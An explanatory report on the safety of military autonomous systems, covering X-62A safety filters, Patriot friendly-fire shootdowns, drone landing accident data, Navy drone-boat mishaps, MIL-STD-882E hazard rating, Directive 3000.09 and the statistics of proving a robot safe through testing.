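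These are good results for software that grew out of the 2020 contest, but rare failures may not show up in so few flights. The software also had help finding its opponent. The War Zone's *Next Big Challenge For AI Dogfighting Is Keeping Track Of Enemies* explains that the two aircraft sent each other their positions by data link, which a real enemy would not do. Officials kept the fight results secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the safety rules made the software less likely to win.

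Later flights still needed the safety limits. In tests of missile avoidance in late 2025, the crew took over after the software dodged a simulated missile, failed to dodge it or exceeded a limit. Aerospace America reports that the software once turned left by rolling right and pushing the nose down, and the crew floated out of their seats.

A safety trip protects the aircraft but interrupts the mission. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler alternative on the same aircraft. Their software constantly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, such as a level turn away from a boundary. It then mixes the pilot's command with that manoeuvre:

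*command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup manoeuvre, where λ = e^(−β × safety margin).*

The margin measures how close the aircraft would come to a limit during the backup manoeuvre, and *β* sets how early the software intervenes. The pilot has nearly full control far from any limit, where *λ* is close to 0, and the backup takes over completely at the limit, where *λ* is 1.

For a ground robot, the backup could be full braking, and the margin could be the distance between the robot and a person after the robot stopped. At 40 km/h, the robot might need 21 metres to stop. If *β* were 0.1 per metre and a person were 50 metres away, the margin would be 29 metres and the software would apply about 6 percent of full braking. At 25 metres it would apply 67 percent, and at 21 metres it would brake fully.

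The system completed all 14 of its test points in September 2024, including some in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the software kept the aircraft between them. In another, the aircraft briefly exceeded its g-force limit by a fraction of a g because it responded to commands with a slight delay. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the model of the vehicle is accurate, so engineers should leave a margin inside the true limit. On a ground robot, the guarantee would also be limited to people the sensors had detected.

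### Do safety and mission success usually go together?

Many people who work with these machines would say that safety and mission success mostly go together, because a crash ends the mission and can destroy the vehicle. Singletary and colleagues point out that collisions with the ground are the leading cause of F-16 deaths. Software that pulls the aircraft up in time saves both the pilot and the aircraft.

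Safety features can also speed up development. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the X-62A's safety trips with letting engineers change the software and fly it again within hours. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Mark Kelly, a former head of Air Combat Command, believed that fighter pilots would resist working with autonomous aircraft unless they were convinced the aircraft were safe.

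Designers can often improve safety and mission performance together. *CRAX* reports that software in its simulated tests can earn higher rewards with more refined strategies while staying within its safety limit. Better sensors could also help a ground robot perform better safely, since a vehicle that detects people sooner can drive faster without hitting more of them.

The two-robot example shows when this argument holds. Suppose the army suspends operations after each strike to investigate, losing *k* missions. If *k* is more than about 18, the fast policy completes fewer missions in the long run than the cautious one, so even a commander who cares only about the mission should choose the cautious policy. If the army loses only a few missions per strike, the fast policy still completes more.

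The army loses the missions only if somebody reports the strike. If it learns of only one strike in five, it would have to lose more than 92 missions after each reported strike to remove the fast policy's advantage. Armies are likely to notice when a robot injures one of their own soldiers or destroys an expensive vehicle, but they may never hear about a resident whom a supply robot hits at night in a town under fire.

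People's power over the programme also affects their safety. Pilots can refuse to fly beside an aircraft they consider dangerous, and a general has to take that seriously, but residents cannot refuse to share their street with a robot. Safety and mission success are therefore most likely to go together for crews and troops and least likely for civilians, so a separate safety limit would help civilians most.

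## What do accidents with fielded systems show?

Accidents with fielded systems show that harm can occur even when a person makes the final decision, and that more autonomy does not always cause harm. In 2003, a US Patriot missile crew shot down a friendly aircraft after making the launch decision themselves. Automatic landing has probably prevented some drone crashes, although the published figures are not enough to determine how many. In 2025, a drone boat capsized another boat after someone on shore reportedly unlocked its autonomy by mistake.

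### Patriot's two firing modes

Patriot is a US Army system that fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its software tracks objects on radar and classifies them. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it (management by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception).

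Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, and the Army at first advised against using the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to control every step, and the Army came to rely on the mode after the 1991 Gulf War.

In Iraq in 2003, Patriot did very well at its main task, defending against ballistic missiles. Crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, counted eight successes and one probable success, while the US Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports nine successes.

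That score leaves out two other engagements, in which Patriot shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts all 11 engagements by US units, 18 percent of which hit friendly aircraft.

### The British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the misidentification happened.

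Patriot's software identified these missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land. The battery also sent out an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code. The Tornado did not answer. Its identification equipment had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and the aircrew did not know about it.

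The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The British inquiry found that they had followed their rules of engagement, and so did US Central Command, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on identifying false alarms.

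The crew also had little other information, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the missile launched itself.

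Approval protects people only if the person giving it can tell when the software is wrong. The Patriot crew saw a misleading symbol on the screen, and the lack of a reply seemed to confirm it. A ground-robot operator who receives a "hostile" label without clear video would be in much the same position.

### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before each launch. According to Hawley's 2017 account, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

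Radar interference then made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for the target with its own seeker, found the F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

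*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command gave a different account, in which the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. If that is right, somebody chose to fire at a false target, whereas Hawley says that nobody had decided to fire. Hawley led the Army's later study of why Patriot operators had been so ready to trust the system, but *Patriot Wars* is a personal account and the Army's inquiry reports are classified, so outsiders cannot tell which version is right.

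If Hawley is right, the new safeguard had a serious weakness. The standby setting was meant to give people time to think, but it worked only if the officer remembered what the batteries would do when standby ended.

### Rare errors among 41,000 flights

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the campaign, and Patriot shot down two of them, or one in 20,500. Yet US crews hit a friendly aircraft two of the 11 times they fired. The two rates differ so much because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy ballistic missile, so even a tiny chance of error on each flight was enough to produce two shootdowns.

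The Defense Science Board considered the system's procedures a poor match for these conditions. The procedures were largely automatic and taught operators to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board also found that the encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that batteries often lacked information from other radars.

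According to Hawley's 2007 report, operational tests had already shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but neither software updates nor operator training fully dealt with the problem. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that operators had let some of their awareness skills "atrophy" after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. The general in charge of air defence training asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, warn of the same problem on warships, where automation is most likely to need human help in the situations that are hardest to understand at short notice.

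The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, first responded to the F/A-18 accident by barring them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but crews often have too little time to ask when a ballistic missile is incoming. No more ballistic missiles arrived during the campaign, so the restriction was never tested.

Later the Army added satellite radios, improved the classification software and put more checks into the decision to fire. Instructors now use scenarios like those of 2003 to teach operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still not much longer. The head of the British air force's Strike Command recommended checking every aircraft's identification equipment after take-off and modifying Tornados so that a cockpit warning would show if the equipment failed.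 Either change might have saved the Tornado that was lost, and neither involves artificial intelligence.

### Did automatic landing make drones safer?

In the 2000s, a remote pilot landed each US Air Force Predator drone from a control station near the runway, while the Army's smaller Shadow drone landed itself. In April 2009, John Young, the Pentagon's outgoing head of procurement, argued that the Air Force was losing aircraft unnecessarily because the Predator could not land itself.

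Landing a Predator by hand was hard. A general at Kandahar told GCN (2009) that pilots had to type commands on a keyboard while looking through what felt like "a soda straw". The aircraft was also low on fuel by the end of a mission, which made it light and hard to control in a crosswind.

The Shadow's landing system used a radar beside the runway to track a transponder on the aircraft. Software compared the aircraft's position with the correct descent path and sent corrections to its speed, pitch and roll. If a gust pushed the aircraft too far off the path, the software broke off the landing and tried again. An executive at the Shadow's manufacturer said that it had flown over 100,000 missions with very few landing incidents caused by the system, but the executive was speaking from memory and had an interest in presenting the system favorably.

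Pentagon figures in the same article show that the Air Force had lost 65 of its 195 Predators in Class A mishaps, the most serious category. About 15 percent of the accidents happened during landing. If the same share applies to the 65 losses, landing accounts for about 10 of them. Defense Daily quotes Young's estimate that automatic landing could have prevented about a sixth of the losses, or 11 aircraft. That is probably closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that the software would have safely landed every aircraft that a pilot crashed while landing. The estimate is also uncertain because news outlets reported Young's remarks differently and his staff later corrected them, according to The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* (2009).

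The Army's later record shows that automatic landing is a poor indicator of overall safety. Its Gray Eagle, a larger aircraft derived from the Predator, also lands automatically. The table uses accident counts and flight hours from C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018).

| Aircraft and year | Accidents | Flight hours | Hours per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, 2011 | 69 | 126,874 | 1,839 |
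| Shadow, 2014 | 42 | 55,537 | 1,322 |
| Shadow, 2017 | 29 | 77,015 | 2,656 |
| Gray Eagle, 2011 | 2 | 54,735 | 27,368 |
| Gray Eagle, 2016 | 15 | about 76,600 | 5,108 |
| Gray Eagle, 2017 | 12 | 77,389 | 6,449 |

In 2011, the Gray Eagle flew about 15 times as many hours per accident as the Shadow, although both landed automatically. By 2017, it flew only 2.4 times as many. Other factors clearly mattered more than automatic landing. Of the Gray Eagle's 35 Class A mishaps from 2011 to 2017, at least 11 appear to have involved engine trouble, and in seven the aircraft lost its radio link.

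Comparing the Army's aircraft with the Predator is harder still, because a Class A mishap in these figures is defined mainly as one causing more than $1 million in damage. The Shadow was cheap enough that destroying one did not qualify. It had 271 mishaps but only one in Class A, so its Class A rate would make it look almost free of accidents.

The two services also used their aircraft differently. Air & Space Forces Magazine replied to Young that the Air Force was keeping 35 patrols of Predators and larger Reapers in the air at once over Iraq and Afghanistan, while the Army's version of the Predator was not yet ready for combat. New aircraft also tend to crash more often. Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018), in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, criticise an earlier comparison that gave the Predator 14.2 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours and the crewed A-10 1.6. At the start of the period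 compared, the Predator fleet had flown about 17,000 hours in total and the A-10 fleet nearly 3.8 million.

Automatic landing removes some sources of error, such as the poor view and awkward controls, so it probably prevented some crashes. But automation also causes accidents of its own. *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents* (Williams, 2006) lists it as one of three kinds of flight-control problem behind drone accidents, along with confusing controls and handovers between control stations.

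The fairest test would compare landing accidents per 1,000 landings for the same aircraft with and without automatic landing. The Reaper might make this possible, because the Air Force finished testing automatic take-off and landing on it in October 2020, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *MQ-9 Program Office completes ATLC testing*. The tests included landing after the radio link had failed, which a remote pilot cannot do. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reports that the Reaper still needs a human crew to oversee these landings.

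Most of these accidents destroyed equipment and hurt nobody, but some endangered people. The Shadow's only Class A mishap was a collision with a crewed C-130 transport aircraft over Afghanistan in 2011. Another Shadow crashed into a political party's office in Mosul, Iraq, in September 2009. The mishap figures would rank a cheap drone that narrowly missed someone as less serious than an expensive one that broke up on an empty runway.

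### Drone boats off California

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a US Navy drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor for a test. The drone's engine started, and the drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy command said the drone had received an "inadvertent command" but did not say whether a person or a technical fault had sent it.

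A fuller account comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, which Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) quotes at length. The drone boat's autonomy was meant to stay off until it was well out to sea. A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock on its autonomous mode. The software then steered to keep the drone 80 metres from every other object, which was impossible while it was tied to the support boat. The drone swerved from side to side, and the captain had no way to take control. After the captain fell in, the drone turned back towards the capsized support boat, and another crew steered between the drone and the captain.

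The 80-metre rule would normally protect people by keeping the drone away from them, but it helped to cause this accident because the drone was on a tow rope. As in Hawley's account of the F/A-18, one person's action set off automatic behaviour that the person had not intended. The Navy's test team stopped work to review safety. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently. Both changes make an unintended start less likely, but Manson does not mention a stop control for the captain of the towing boat, who was in the most danger.

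A second accident followed in July, during a test to showcase the Pentagon's best drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix its software, another hit its side and vaulted over its deck. Nobody was aboard either boat. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, cites an anonymous source with direct knowledge who blamed both accidents on human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software. The Navy declined to comment. The Pentagon later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

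In May, about 30 drone boats had rejected their operators' inputs and automatically idled during another exercise, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. They became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Stopping is usually the safest response for a ground robot that loses its operator, but a stopped boat can drift, and other vessels have to avoid it. In July, one boat stalled and the other hit it.

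Mission measures showed little sign of these problems. In April 2025, the Navy's drone-boat office had publicly praised a software demonstration as a major step forward. The wider Pentagon programme delivered hundreds of drones against its main target of thousands by August, and it counted each delivery whether or not the drone was safe to tow.

The US government has published much more about a civilian accident. In August 2024, a motor yacht on Lake Erie ran over a 16-foot (5-metre) research drone boat owned by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the drone was hard to detect and that its operators had not monitored it properly, according to *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026). The board made six recommendations. It also found that no standard covers how visible such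 boats must be or how they avoid collisions, according to *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026). Makers of military drone boats can learn far more from the board's report than from the Navy's few sentences about what happened in June.

### What the accident records leave out

None of these accidents involved a ground robot, which works much closer to people than a Predator does. The lessons about training and confusing modes probably apply to ground robots too, but the accident rates do not.

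Accident counts also mean little without the hours of use. The Shadow's accident rate rose by 39 percent between 2011 and 2014, even though its accidents fell from 69 to 42, because it flew less than half as many hours in 2014.

For ground robots, even operating hours may not be enough to measure risk, because the risk depends on how often the robots come near people. Ukraine's monthly mission totals would give an injury rate per mission if someone also counted the injuries. But an army planning to use the same robots in a crowded town would also need to know how many of those missions brought a robot near people.

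Near misses could reveal problems before anyone is hurt, but operators often don't report them. ASASI's *HF of RPAS* (2021), a presentation to Australian air safety investigators, notes that drone pilots have filed relatively few reports with NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation incidents. It also shows a traditional ratio of 600 minor events and 30 reportable incidents for each major accident. The ratio comes from older industrial research and may be quite wrong for robots, but it suggests how much an army misses by investigating only serious accidents.

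One remedy is to ask operators directly. In the 1940s, researchers asked pilots to recall their errors and found that many came from poor cockpit design, which led manufacturers to standardise cockpits. An army could similarly question robot operators and the soldiers who walk beside the machines.

Records can also misstate the cause. The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes both the July collision and the capsizing to software glitches. Its summary is AI-generated and omits the mistaken command that the Navy had already acknowledged. Counting causes from such entries would overstate how often software fails by itself and understate how often people misunderstand what mode the system is in.

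Injuries to civilians are the hardest to count. A resident may have no way to tell the army that a robot caused an injury, and people near the front may blame a shell or a mine instead.

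## How do armed forces set and test a safety requirement?

Armed forces set a safety requirement by listing the ways a system could hurt someone, rating how bad and how likely each is, and deciding who may accept the risk that remains. Showing that a robot meets the requirement is much harder. A trial of 30 missions gives a fair idea of how often a robot completes its task. But to show that it hits fewer than one in every 1,000 people it encounters, testers need about 3,000 encounters in which it hits no one.

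### Rating one hazard under MIL-STD-882

The US military's main method is set out in the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a standard for finding hazards and reducing their risk throughout a system's life. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates the current text to 27 September 2023. A 2024 briefing published by NDIA, a defence industry association, listed 62 gaps in the standard and outlined a possible revision F. Revision E was still in use in May 2026, when the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026) cited it.

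Suppose the Army is buying a driverless supply truck that will travel with soldiers on foot. Engineers start by describing each hazard, a condition that could lead to an accident. For example, the truck drives at up to 40 km/h among soldiers, and its software may not detect one who is crouching in grass. Writing only "the truck might hit someone" would be too vague to show what needs fixing. Engineers would list failed brakes and a lost radio link separately because they need different remedies.

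The engineers next rate the hazard's severity as "catastrophic", the worst of four categories, because a heavy truck can kill. They then estimate how likely a death is over the life of one truck, using the standard's example figures for each level of probability. Finally, they use a matrix to combine severity and probability into a risk rating.

| Probability level | Chance over the life of one truck | Risk rating if the accident is fatal |
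|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High |
| Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium |

These levels are strict for a vehicle that often meets people. If the truck has 1,000 encounters in its life and hits one in every 10,000 people it meets, it has about a 10 percent chance of hitting somebody. That makes the risk high, even if only one strike in ten is fatal. If every strike were fatal, the truck would have to hit fewer than one in every million people it meets to reach the "remote" level.

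The result also depends on whether engineers rate each truck or the whole fleet. If each truck has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone, a fleet of 100 has a chance of nearly 1 in 10. A programme that rates one truck at a time could therefore make the same danger look much smaller.

### How much control does the software have?

Engineers can estimate how often brakes will fail from the record of similar brakes, but new software has no such record. The standard therefore classifies software also by how much control it has over the hazard. This category and the hazard's severity determine how much checking the software needs.

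| Software control category | Example on the truck | Work required if a failure could kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Software drives, and nothing else could stop the truck in time | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Software drives, but an independent device or a person has time to stop the truck | Same as category 1 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Software issues a command that takes effect only if an independent controller confirms it | Same, but without analysing the code |
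| 4. Influential | Software gives the operator information for planning a route | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| 5. No safety impact | Software records fuel use | None |

"Autonomous" here means that nothing can intervene in time, which is narrower than its meaning on the scales of autonomy. A truck driving at walking pace beside a soldier with a stop button might be in category 2, but the same software could be in category 1 at 40 km/h if the soldier could no longer react fast enough. Both categories require the same work for a fatal hazard, so a programme can't use the soldier as a reason to check the software less. If it leaves the work unfinished, it has to record the software's contribution as a high risk.

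This approach suits conventional software better than image recognition. Analysing the code may reveal that a programmer used the wrong units for distance, but a neural network that mistakes a crouching soldier for a bush may contain no coding error. Engineers can find that weakness only by testing the network on many crouching soldiers.

### Choosing safeguards and accepting the remaining risk

The standard ranks safeguards from most to least preferred. For the truck, they could be:

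1. **Eliminate the hazard:** send supplies along a route that soldiers on foot never use, with no one loading or unloading while the truck can move.
2. **Change the design:** build the truck so that it cannot exceed 15 km/h near troops.
3. **Add a safety device:** fit an emergency brake with its own sensor and computer.
4. **Add a warning:** sound a horn when the truck approaches someone.
5. **Rely on procedures, training or protective equipment:** order soldiers to stay 10 metres away.

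The later measures depend more on people doing the right thing. A soldier under fire may not hear the horn or remember the 10 metres, and a horn could also reveal the convoy to the enemy. For the same reason, a speed limit built into the truck is better than an order to drive slowly.

The standard leaves a lot to engineers' judgement. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) points out that it gives little guidance on which specific measures each level of risk requires, and proposes using a car-industry safety standard alongside it. The contract also affects which parts of MIL-STD-882 are mandatory. If a contract cites the standard without naming particular tasks, only the core sections are mandatory, according to Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 System Safety*.

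Someone must formally accept the remaining risk before the truck exposes people to it. Only the service's top acquisition official can accept a high risk. A programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes, can accept a serious one, and the programme manager can accept a medium or low one. If the new safeguards cut the truck's lifetime chance of killing someone to 1 in 2,000, the decision would move from the top official to the programme executive officer.

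A representative of the system's users must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk, which gives soldiers a say in the decision. Residents of a town on the truck's route face the same hazard but have no equivalent representative.

### Extra guidance for unmanned systems

Under a 2007 Defense Department safety guide for unmanned systems, operators should treat a system as unsafe until they have verified that it is in a safe state. Designers should make the system obey only valid commands, prevent dangerous combinations of modes, and have it enter a predetermined state if it loses its control link.

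Several of these principles apply to the accidents with fielded systems. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the Patriot batteries were in a dangerous combination of modes. A mistaken command triggered the drone boat accident off California. Following the guide might have prevented both accidents, but only if designers had foreseen those situations.

### What does Directive 3000.09 require?

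The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, is the best-known US policy on military autonomy. It covers weapons, including armed vehicles that a person drives remotely, but not unarmed vehicles, even if they drive themselves. The supply truck would therefore be covered only if the Army mounted a weapon on it.

The directive is mainly meant to prevent weapons from attacking people or objects that commanders did not intend to target, rather than to prevent accidents such as a robot running over a soldier. But it also requires safety engineering under MIL-STD-882E, which should cover how an armed robot drives as well as how it shoots.

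Weapons must go through realistic testing, and their controls must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system does. The design must also allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that this phrase has no agreed definition. US diplomats said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on the situation.

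An autonomous weapon, which can select and attack targets without further human action, usually needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the officials must check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets.

Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected do not need this review. Supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden attacks by engaging objects such as missiles are also exempt, which would probably include a Patriot battery in automatic mode. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

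The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", so officials must decide how much danger a mission justifies. Outsiders cannot easily check those decisions. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

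CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in July, so some of the 2023 requirements may have changed since. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports a separate effort in Congress, but the panel's approval does not make the rules law.

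### The British safety case

Britain's Defence Standard 00-056 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. A US team could also write one, but the US standard, MIL-STD-882, is built around rating and accepting individual hazards.

The British approach makes it harder to reuse evidence where it doesn't apply. An argument that the truck is safe on a fenced desert track would not cover a market street, because the people and their behaviour are different. The Army would need new evidence or tighter limits on how it used the truck.

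British law also requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". In practice, they must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose better sensors for the fleet would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths, and officials value preventing a death at £2 million. The benefit is £200,000, so they should buy the sensors at £100,000 and probably even at £300,000. A risk can therefore meet a numerical limit and still be too high if there is a cheap way to reduce it.

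The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and check it. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. An army could make the same mistake about a robot it has used for years without a recorded injury.

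### Safer trials can leave gaps in the evidence

Before soldiers train with a new system, the US Army's test command issues a safety release, which describes the known hazards and sets conditions such as a maximum speed, a minimum distance from people or a ban on driving at night. Test teams then add other safeguards, which are all sensible but each leave something untested.

| Safeguard | How it protects people | What it can leave untested |
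|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Takes control when the software seems to be making a mistake | Whether the software would have corrected itself |
| Separation distance | Keeps people out of the vehicle's reach | Detection and braking at close range |
| Remote stop | Lets test staff halt the vehicle | Whether it would have stopped by itself |
| Safety release | Limits the conditions of the trial | Behaviour outside those conditions |

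Earlier trials used several of these safeguards, such as low speed at Fort Bliss, and safety pilots and minimum separation in the X-62A's dogfights. Their results are most informative about operation under those safeguards. A truck that has always stayed 50 metres from people could drive thousands of kilometres without having to brake for someone 10 metres away.

Frederick (2024) says in *A Safety Reasoning Copilot Design for Future Uncrewed Ground Vehicles (UGVs)* that direct human control is still the expected way to keep uncrewed vehicles safe in complicated places such as junctions. This makes sense for a safety driver in the cab, who has a good view and immediate access to the brakes. It is less reassuring when the person is working remotely, given how badly manual operators did in the Florida model city.

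A safety driver also makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose the driver brakes in 30 of 3,000 encounters and the truck hits nobody. Without the driver, the truck might have hit anywhere from zero to 30 people, a strike rate of up to 1 in 100. Reporting only "no collisions" would hide this uncertainty. Engineers can replay the recorded data in a simulator to estimate what would have happened without the driver.

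Testers can fill some of these gaps with mannequins that move along a rail or on a small remote-controlled platform. This lets them test close encounters at full speed without risking a person, and reduce the distance as the truck is shown to perform safely. But a mannequin does not hesitate, turn back or dive for cover, so the most unpredictable human behaviour is still the hardest to test.

### How many encounters are enough?

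Suppose the truck has the same chance *p* of striking a person in every encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance of no strikes in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. If the truck strikes nobody, the 95 percent upper limit on its strike rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.*

After 3,000 encounters without a strike, the upper limit on the truck's strike rate is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A truck with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing those encounters without a strike. If the truck strikes something during the test, usually a mannequin, the testers need more encounters to show the same limit.

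| Strike rate to rule out | Encounters needed with no strikes | With one strike | With two strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Testing mission success takes far less evidence than testing safety. If the truck completes 27 of 30 missions, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 73 to 98 percent, which is wide but rules out a truck that fails half the time. If the truck met two people on each mission and struck none, those 60 encounters would show only that it strikes fewer than about 1 person in 20, which is far too weak to show that it is safe.

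A truck also has to be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. If the requirement is 1 strike in 1,000 encounters and the truck's true rate is 1 in 3,000, it has a 37 percent chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a strike. At 1 in 30,000, the chance rises to 90 percent. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that a truck is too dangerous, and an army may have to pay for a longer test to find out.

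At 100 encounters a day, a test of 3,000 encounters would take a month. Showing that the truck meets the MIL-STD-882 example, by hitting fewer than one person in a million, would take 3 million encounters, or 82 years at the same pace. No army will test one truck for that long, so armies have to combine tests with simulation, engineering analysis and restrictions on where the truck can go.

Several safeguards can reduce the testing needed. Suppose the truck would hit someone only if its main software and a separate emergency brake both failed. If each fails less than once in 32 encounters and the failures are independent, both will fail together less than once in about 1,000. Testers could show that each safeguard meets its limit with about 95 failure-free trials, though their confidence in the combined result could be as low as 90 percent. Independence is again the weak assumption, so testers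 need to look specifically for conditions, such as smoke, that could defeat both safeguards at once.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the encounters are independent. If testers run 100 different scenes 30 times each, and the truck always does the same thing in the same scene, they have only 100 independent results. The upper limit is then about 3 in 100, not 1 in 1,000.

The mix of people in the trial also matters. If only 30 of the 3,000 encounters involve someone crouching or lying down, the trial shows only that the truck hits fewer than about one in ten of those people. An overall limit of 1 in 1,000 could therefore hide a serious danger to wounded soldiers. Testers should set a limit for each important group and include more of the difficult cases.

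Distance driven is a poor substitute for encounters with pedestrians in a safety test. Frederick cites data up to 2021 that show 4.1 crashes per million miles for human drivers and 9.1 for driverless cars. To show that a truck crashes less often than those human drivers, testers would need about 730,000 miles (1.2 million km) without a crash. If most of those miles were on empty roads, the test would still provide little evidence of how safe the truck is around pedestrians.

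### What happens after a software update?

If the developer changes the software that recognises people after the truck completes its 3,000 encounters, the test results apply only to the old version. The new version may detect more people overall but fewer who are lying down, so on the strictest view the testers would have to repeat all 3,000 encounters. With monthly updates, that would take 36,000 encounters a year.

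For weapons, Directive 3000.09 addresses this problem by requiring appropriate testing of changes made after the first operational tests, to ensure that the changes have not weakened critical safety features. If an update adds a new operating state, such as a new driving mode, the Pentagon's testing office can require separate tests of it. A large enough change to an autonomous weapon may also require a new senior review.

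The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. This lets them correct a dangerous fault or respond to a new enemy tactic, but quick updates leave less time for repeat tests. The pace of updates may increase. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September.

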